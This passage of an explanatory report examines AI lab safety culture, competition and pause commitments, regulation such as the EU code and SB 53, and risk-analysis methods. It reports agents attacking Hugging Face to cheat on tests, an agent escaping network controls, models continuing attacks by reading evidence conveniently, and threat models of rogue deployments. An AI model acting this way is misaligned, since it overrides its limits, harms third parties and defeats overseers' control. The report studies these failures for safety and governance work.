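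The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan tested whether an attacker could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The estimates are also imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank among models with similar scores means little.

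OpenAI's first place is hard to interpret because only months earlier its agents had attacked another company to cheat on a test. Gray Swan tested finished products, whereas the agents in the July incident included research models running without the instructions and safeguards that customers get. OpenAI may also have learned from the incident and trained its newer models differently, which would count in favour of its culture. Or its models may have become better at recognising a test. The public results don't show which of these explanations is right.

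Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the committee that can delay its releases. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. These connections matter when judging how independent the evidence for OpenAI's lead is, but they don't suggest that the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data.

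### Legal duties

Until recently, AI labs had almost complete control over their own culture. Two sets of rules, one European and one Californian, now address it directly.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Signatories promise to make particular people responsible for managing these risks and to give them enough staff, money and computing power. If a similar promise had bound OpenAI in 2023, Leike's team could have cited a firmer commitment than a public pledge.

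Signatories to the European code also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". According to the code, one sign of this is that leaders explain the safety rules to staff, who can challenge decisions. Another is that risk assessors are independent enough to report unwelcome findings. Employees also say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on the reports it receives. It tells staff every year about its whistleblower policy and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks.

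This is close to the evidence an outsider would want, and an anonymous survey is much harder to dismiss than a single resignation. But the company runs the survey, and the code does not require it to publish the results. Signing the code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

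Mistral signed the code but came last in the Index, which shows that signing does not by itself make a company careful. It is too early to conclude that the rules have failed, because the Commission could not fine companies for breaking these parts of the Act until August 2026, two months after the Index stopped collecting evidence.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter.

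The last of these duties could matter most, because it forces people to report some bad news upward. It might have helped at OpenAI in 2026, where early warnings about the agents did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. But someone would first have had to recognise that the warnings pointed to a danger worth reporting, and a quarterly summary could still have arrived after the break-in.

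SB 53's main gap is that its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and posting on X is not a protected way to report. General California law protects other employees who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but it offers less to someone who says a lawful project is far too dangerous, as most of the recent dissenters have.

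### Is culture a cause or a result?

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, attributes the labs' poor grades to incentives. In a December 2025 interview reproduced on Magzter, he said that the lack of regulation puts AI companies in "a race to the bottom" in which they have no incentive to put safety first. Incentives alone don't seem to explain the grades, since labs in the same race range from a C+ to an F in his own institute's Index.

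The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the competing labs face different incentives. The three companies with the highest scores are also among the leaders in capability. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a bigger lead can be more cautious, while one that is behind has more reason to cut corners. The Chinese companies are also subject to a different government's rules, and the Future of Life Institute notes that their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. A low score at xAI or DeepSeek could therefore result from the company's competitive or regulatory position as well as its safety habits.

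OpenAI and Anthropic are a better pair to compare, since they have similar products, investors and ambitions. The Index's reviewers gave Anthropic a clearly higher grade for governance. Coxon, who worked at both, also found that their staff thought about danger differently. But he saw both companies decide to race towards superintelligence. He is only one witness, though Marks gave much the same reasons why companies keep building.

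Culture seems to matter most for precautions that barely slow a lab down. A lab can publish its tests, protect people who object and tell its leaders about an unusual alert without falling behind, and labs differ most in these areas, with governance grades ranging from B to F. Incentives seem to matter more when caution would put a lab behind its competitors. On existential safety, the reviewers gave no company more than a D+, and by their account the four highest-scoring companies had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Missing knowledge may partly explain the low grades, since a lab cannot adopt a method that nobody has invented, but it would not explain why the companies weakened or dropped their pledges.

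Incentives also shape a company's culture over time, partly by determining who stays. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Leike followed them. Each move makes one company more cautious and may leave the other with fewer people who object, so a small difference can grow even if both face the same market. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing tests how durable its culture is. If the company keeps protecting dissenters and delaying models when investors would prefer a release, its culture has some influence independent of incentives. If those habits fade while most of the same people are still in charge, incentives better explain the company's behavior.

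## Whether one lab can slow down alone

If competition determines how careful labs can be, a lab that takes more care than its rivals should soon fall behind or abandon the extra care. At least one lab should be able to slow down for a while and stay near the front if labs have more freedom than that. Two decisions in 2026 provide a rough test. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and OpenAI, which many people considered the less cautious company, stopped some of its training.

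### Anthropic's promise

Labs make such promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if one of its models became able to help people make biological weapons. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, with no exception for what rivals might do.

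Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations involving highly capable models.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
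|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All its competitors have strong safety measures | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close rival takes few precautions. A promise would matter most then, because that is when a lab is under the most pressure to cut corners.

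Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an accompanying post. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND had concluded, for instance, that no one could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Firstpost quotes another statement, in which the company cited "heightened competition".

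Anthropic says it had dealt with ambiguous tests by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards, so they were not a sufficient reason to drop the promise. The third reason is stronger. A company that promises to wait for safeguards it cannot build alone may have to wait indefinitely. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that a rival would force it to break it, before any rival had done so.

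Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. The new version does make those arguments easier to inspect, because Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers would create anyway, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report. However, Anthropic could change or drop these requirements too, and by July it had revised the policy four more times.

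### OpenAI's limit

OpenAI had made a narrower allowance for competitors earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stricter than the other developer's.

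The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If every lab had the same clause, none could use it to adopt weaker safeguards than a rival's, so safeguards might fall towards the level of the least careful lab but not below it. The clause also applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main statements about the events of summer 2026.

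The dispute that summer was about a different part of the framework. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development of any model that reached its highest level of danger, called Critical, until it had specified safeguards to match. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
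- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several experts said that this limit had been reached. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, as saying that "a plain reading" of the framework supported this view. Johnston conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, since it might require more serious flaws than the agents had used. But that phrase appears only in the first condition. To deny that the second was met, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack was not new or that Hugging Face was not well defended.

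OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the matter. On 1 September it described another model, Astra, as the first it had placed at the Critical level, which implies that it had not placed the model behind the break-in at that level. It had already locked that model away, so a Critical label might have changed little. Still, the episode showed that outsiders could not tell from the framework when OpenAI had to stop.

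A similar dispute had arisen in February, when experts said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Competition does not force a lab to write rules vague enough that it can decide later what they mean, although Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests suggests that precise rules are hard to write.

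### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI then paused training, which a purely competitive account would not predict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the pause, and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the company's first for safety reasons. A second pause followed in September.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
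|---|---|
| Research runs in which its top models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | From just after the break-in, with each type of work resuming once it met new rules |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, starting in late July |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training of its most advanced models, after another escape | From late September, until it had fixed and tested the fault |

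Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the first pause. OpenAI said it had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar stock-market listing. Closer monitoring will cost more over time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run it.

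OpenAI cited both the break-in and the discovery that Astra might be Critical as reasons for the pause. The break-in probably prompted it, because OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The pledge in the framework therefore cannot have started the pause, though it may have helped prolong it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September the company had confirmed the rating, restarted the large run and decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It was also rewriting the framework.

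OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause as well. Its agents had just attacked another company, the authorities were investigating, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, says in Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and many researchers care about safety, so caution can sometimes help a lab compete.

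Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also slowed down, possibly during part of the same period. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, which were reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to each other.

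Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, beginning at about the time of OpenAI's second pause. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, ranked the newest of them behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was still among the leaders after stopping some of its most important training for weeks. This is good evidence that a leading lab can take a short pause and stay among the leaders, but little evidence about a long one. Some of the setback may also not show until later models appear.

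The pause was also too short for its purpose. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, considers this a sign that the August improvements were insufficient. OpenAI admitted to a gap in its network controls and paused training again. Pausing twice in three months shows some willingness to accept delays, but both times OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped.

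### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July, during OpenAI's first pause, more than 1,200 staff at the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that pauses by single companies were not enough. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

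The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, rather than a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to a need that may arise "at some point in the future".

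By September the executives were more direct. On the 12th, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international rules. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, as quoted in the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). He also warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed that development should slow, and the whole sequence took nine hours by the count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

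These statements required little sacrifice, but NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing, which could cost the company a good deal. Over the next ten weeks, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released new top models. That does not prove that they ignored the call, since much of the training may have come earlier and Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast". But without agreed measurements, nobody outside the labs can tell whether they slowed down at all.

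### Is competition an excuse?

A lab that says it cannot stop alone may really be trapped, or it may be excusing something it wants to do anyway. Several facts support the second reading. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any rival had tested it. OpenAI paused and kept its position. And when the heads of four labs each say that the others leave them no choice, the race they describe is largely among their own companies.

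The labs' lobbying is also evidence of whether they feel trapped, because a company that does has a strong reason to seek rules that would bind its competitors too. Altman pressed for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model on a visit to Washington in late July, but he also told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

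The labs' defenders can reply that a two-week delay is very different from a year-long one. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that labs earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasts four months, a two-week delay uses up about 12 per cent of it, and a four-month delay uses up all of it. This assumes that competitors keep to their own schedules. If they are delayed as well, the profitable period starts later but is no shorter, so a shared slowdown would cost each lab much less than a lone one.

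Defenders also point out that even an agreement among all the leading American labs would not bind developers in China, who release capable models that anyone can download. The defenders reject the suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch or a way to get rules that shut out smaller firms. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. He is probably right about them, but people can sincerely hold beliefs that suit their employer.

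Whether competition is a good excuse depends on what the lab is asked to give up. It is a poor excuse for failing to monitor a dangerous test or pass on a warning, and after 2026 it is a poor excuse for refusing to pause for a few weeks. It is a more plausible excuse for refusing to pause for many months. No leading lab has tried a pause that long, so nobody knows whether it would be ruinous. Labs are also responsible for how they describe their position. If Anthropic could not keep an unconditional promise in a competitive market, it could have foreseen much of the difficulty when it made the promise in 2023.

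### Remedies that change the situation

The right remedy depends on the labs' incentives. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down fails unless somebody punishes cheating. But the executives say they would slow down if the others did. If they mean it, they are in an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do too. They would then need proof of one another's restraint more than penalties. Since outsiders can't tell which game the labs are playing, a sensible remedy would work in both.

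| Remedy | How it would reduce the pressure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labs | Nobody gains by racing while the others wait | The leading labs endorse the idea, but have announced no binding terms |
| Liability and fines | Harm costs the company that causes it | Partly in force, with low maximum fines in California |
| Licensing | Nobody may go ahead without permission | The US government holds back some releases without clear public rules |
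| International rules | Labs in other countries face the same limits | Britain has proposed a compact for 2027 |

**Agreements between labs** could be the quickest to reach, since only a few companies would have to sign. One obstacle is that competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so Anthropic has called for a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of pauses that each company chooses for itself.

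An agreement to slow down is hard to verify because there is no simple quantity to count. The computing power used to train a model, the obvious candidate, does not capture improvements in algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold above which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to slow.

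The alternative is to measure what models can do, but Anthropic said in February that such tests are often inconclusive. An agreement might still work if it relied on broad trends across many tests instead of one threshold. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so inspectors could usefully monitor a lab's total supply even if they learned little from the size of any single run.

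Liability would work without anyone having to measure progress, because it makes a company pay for harm it has caused. But the payments must be large enough to matter. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the break-in. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines of that size could change a company's calculations, though in the worst cases they have the same weakness as lawsuits.

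SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But it lets them rewrite those frameworks if they explain why, so a lab that fears a fine may promise less. The sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

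Licensing would remove the advantage of going first, since every company would have to satisfy the same authority before it trained or released a powerful model. The United States already has something like licensing in practice. In summer 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies remained among the leading labs afterwards, which suggests that delays imposed from outside don't necessarily ruin a lab.

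But Nolan describes the American system as having few rules and little transparency, and a lab cannot plan around requirements it has not seen. The system also deals mainly with releases, whereas a licence would have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face only if it had covered training and internal tests.

**International rules** would address the objection about China, but they are the furthest from being in place. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

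The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for this purpose than a group of allies. The compact's four subjects do not include a limit on speed, so it would not slow anyone down by itself. But if the labs and governments are in an assurance game, they most lack disclosure and independent checks, which would let each see whether the others were holding back. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the compact would also need penalties, which the announced plan does not include.

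## What risk analysis can do about each kind of cause

Inspectors who visit an AI lab have to know what to look for. Engineers who work with aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have been developing methods for this since the 1940s. The older methods are good at finding individual mistakes and broken parts, but they work less well for structural causes such as pressure to release a product, which can weaken many people's work at once.

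### Four methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Causes it helps to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One possible accident, and failure rates for the parts involved | The combinations of failures that would cause it, and their probability | Errors and broken parts, and shared causes if the analyst adds them |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts or steps | A ranked list of the ways each could fail | Single lapses, including careless ones |
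| Safety case | A claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence | An argument that a regulator or board can accept or reject | Missing tests and weak evidence |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | The losses to prevent, and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe decisions at each level, and reasons why people might make them | Poor feedback, missing authority and conflicting goals, as well as errors |

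An analyst drawing a fault tree writes the accident at the top and the events that would have to happen first below it. The analyst joins these events with "and" if all of them are necessary and with "or" if any one is enough. For OpenAI's 2026 incident, the top event would be agents breaking into another company. The agents have to attempt it, they have to reach the internet, and everyone who could stop them has to miss it or react too late. They might reach the internet through a flaw in an internal service or through a badly configured network. The analyst adds the probabilities at each "or" if they are small, and multiplies them at each "and", which is correct only if the events are independent.

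In an FMEA the analyst works the other way, from the parts to the consequences. Many companies score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. An FMEA of OpenAI's tests would probably have revealed that monitors were missing. But the analyst considers failures one at a time, so the method is poorly suited to what Perrow called normal accidents, in which several small failures combine.

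Britain has required a safety case for every offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the operator explains why it believes the installation is safe, so a regulator can see which claim depends on which test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review, that a few AI developers already write safety cases for particular risks. They warn that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety. A safety case that covers only a model's behaviour may never address whether tired or hurried staff would act on an alert.

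Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a co-author of the critique of Perrow by Dulac and colleagues, developed STPA because many accidents happen without any part breaking. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls whom, from the machine up through operators and managers to the regulator, with instructions going down and information coming back up.
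3. For each instruction or action, look for four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a sensible person or a working machine might do the unsafe thing anyway.

OpenAI's incident supplies an example of all four kinds of unsafe decision in the third step, though they are much easier to spot afterwards.

| Unsafe decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Failing to act when it is necessary | On-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June |
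| Acting when it is dangerous | OpenAI ran the tests without the monitors it used for much of its other work |
| Acting at the wrong time | OpenAI shut down the last version of the models on 29 July, ten days after it began stopping the tests |
| Ending a precaution too soon | OpenAI resumed the tests two days after staff found signs of a takeover |

The fourth step can turn a list of mistakes into an account of their causes. At OpenAI, an analyst would look for where communication failed between the leaders who dealt with the July outage and the staff who had seen the message board. The same reasoning applies between developers and regulators. European law does not require a developer to report serious incidents until it has put a model on the market, so a regulator might have heard nothing about trouble during internal tests.

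Competition is harder to draw. Rival labs appear side by side in the diagram, and nobody above them has authority over how fast they all go. An analyst can record that gap as an important finding, but the diagram doesn't show how strongly the rivals pressure one another. A race model is better for studying that pressure.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a lab has three safeguards against releasing a dangerous model: a set of tests, an automated monitor and a manager's review. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

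Now suppose that a tenth of the time the lab is under heavy pressure to release. The testers have to hurry, somebody narrows the monitor's coverage to save computing power, and the manager badly wants to say yes. Each safeguard then fails half the time. The overall average is still one in ten, so without the pressure each must fail less often, at a rate q:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × q = 0.1, which gives q = 0.056.

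The chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.056³ = 0.0127.

That is about 1.27 per cent, or one in 79. The risk is nearly 13 times what the lab calculated, even though it measured every failure rate correctly.

Nearly 99 per cent of these joint failures happen under pressure, so more care at other times would hardly help. If the staff made mistakes only under pressure, the figure would improve from one in 79 to one in 80. Adding a fourth safeguard as good as the other three would halve the risk of a joint failure. It would make a joint failure ten times rarer if the safeguards failed independently, but pressure weakens the new safeguard too. The middle row of the table uses the effect of pressure assumed here, and the other rows show weaker and stronger effects.

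| Failure rate of each safeguard under pressure | All three fail | All four fail, after adding another | All three fail, after removing the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 79 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 80% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 91,000 |

Engineers have known about common-cause failures for decades and can include them in a fault tree. As a shortcut, they often assume that a fixed share of each part's failures comes from something that disables all the parts. In the main example, a share of about 12 per cent would give the right answer.

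Nuclear engineers estimate such shares from long records of equipment failures, which AI labs do not have. A lab would also have to record which safeguards failed on the same occasions. If it tracked each safeguard separately, it would see three failure rates of 10 per cent but miss that any two safeguards fail together 2.8 per cent of the time, instead of the 1 per cent it expected.

### Applications to AI

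Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied several of these ideas to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They drew on systems safety engineering, including the point that causes such as competition and a weak safety culture work indirectly and are easy to overlook. Their most practical proposal was a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers, covering which hazards the work would reduce, whether the method depended on people being reliable, whether using it would make a lab's systems less capable or cost the lab money, and whether the work would also make AI more powerful in general. Hendrycks and his colleagues attached the form to several of their own papers, but it did not become standard practice. Because researchers assessed their own work, the form relied on them to admit that a project they wanted to publish might do harm.

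Other researchers have since tried the engineers' methods more fully. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to AI and found that it could identify sources of harm during both development and operation. Covering development matters because OpenAI's agents did their damage before there was a product to inspect.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to other researchers' sketch of a safety case for AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, but the study used only one scenario, so it does not show how often this happens. Mylius also noted that the leading labs had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of looking for hazards.

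Those frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The aviation standard is defined by harm, whereas a capability threshold leaves out who will use the model, what it connects to and how well the safeguards work. An analyst who looked only at capabilities would have missed nearly everything that people did wrong at OpenAI in 2026.

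The Oxford review also describes a structural problem with how labs set their standards. Some labs judge a new model by how much danger it adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. If every lab accepts a small increase on that basis, the total danger can keep rising without anyone breaking a rule.

In a February 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems by whether researchers lack the science, established methods fit AI badly, or people are failing to apply what they already know. They put the oversight of models that labs use internally in the last category, the only one that resembles carelessness. Five months after the review came out, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face.

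A second warning came in May, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining each company's situation as a whole instead of a single model before release. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", for instance to get themselves more computing power. OpenAI's agents turned out to be pursuing test scores, but the analysis had identified roughly the right kind of danger at the right company. However, it was too general for anyone at OpenAI to work out from it which test to stop.

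The most ambitious application is *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which Sienicki and Sienicki published in October 2026. They call it a conceptual failure-mode analysis, not a standard FMEA, and give no scores or probabilities. They treat human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. They also require separate evidence for each step towards these outcomes. For example, showing that an agent can escape a test does not show that people would be unable to stop it or recover.

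Sienicki and Sienicki examine one sequence in which six barriers fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery. They refuse to combine misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition in a single formula, since each may need different safeguards. Keeping them separate is a sensible way to organise an argument about causes, and they also advise looking for weaknesses that several routes share. But without data, nobody can use their framework to determine which barrier is weakest or how often one pressure would cause several to fail.

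### Working out causes after an accident

After an accident, investigators know what happened and have to explain why. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann (2000) developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System for aviation, which sorts causes into four levels. An investigator starts with the unsafe act nearest the accident and works upwards, so that the inquiry does not end with the last person who could have prevented the accident. The table applies these levels to the Uber crash and OpenAI's incident.

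| Level | Uber crash, 2018 | OpenAI incident, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator watched her phone | On-call staff let the test continue |
| Preconditions | She was alone, on a route she had driven 73 times without a crash | Suspicious activity may look normal during a hacking test |
| Supervision | Supervisors seldom checked the recordings of operators | Leaders resumed the tests without knowing about the message board |
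| Organisation | Uber removed the second operator and had no dedicated safety manager | OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests, and its training had rewarded cheating |

Uber's column is based on the NTSB's findings, but the precondition listed for OpenAI is a guess. The scheme also has no level for influences outside the organisation, such as competitors and regulators, although some later versions add one.

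*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a scheme in the same tradition for unsafe acts by AI agents. Investigators look for mistakes in the agent's observation, understanding, decisions or actions, then for causes in its surroundings, such as its task and tools, and in its design and training. In OpenAI's case, one mistake would be the agents' false belief about the scoring program, and the causes would include the seemingly impossible tasks and the training that had rewarded cheating.

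Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what agents did, along with details of the system and its tools, so that investigators can look for such causes. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. The scheme has no separate level for supervisors or senior managers, so an investigator who relied on it alone could explain why the agents cheated but not why nobody stopped them. It works best alongside Shappell and Wiegmann's levels.

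Days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, METR called on AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A METR report in May had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether the agents deceived people or worked together, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. It also wants them to judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

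That takes a lot of access. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see what changed. The outside investigators at OpenAI had much less access, and could not run the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had locked it away. METR's later agreement with Anthropic, to investigate four attacks by that company's models, gives investigators far more access. It lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information.

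Anthropic's investigation shows how much a first explanation can change. On 30 July the company said its incidents looked more like operational failures, because its models seemed to believe they were attacking targets in a simulation. It withdrew that account after a closer look, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The company reached this view partly through an experiment that could not be done with people. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the middle of an attack and changed what they could see. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when it was given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw hints that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased model had originally stopped its attack after realising that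 the target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

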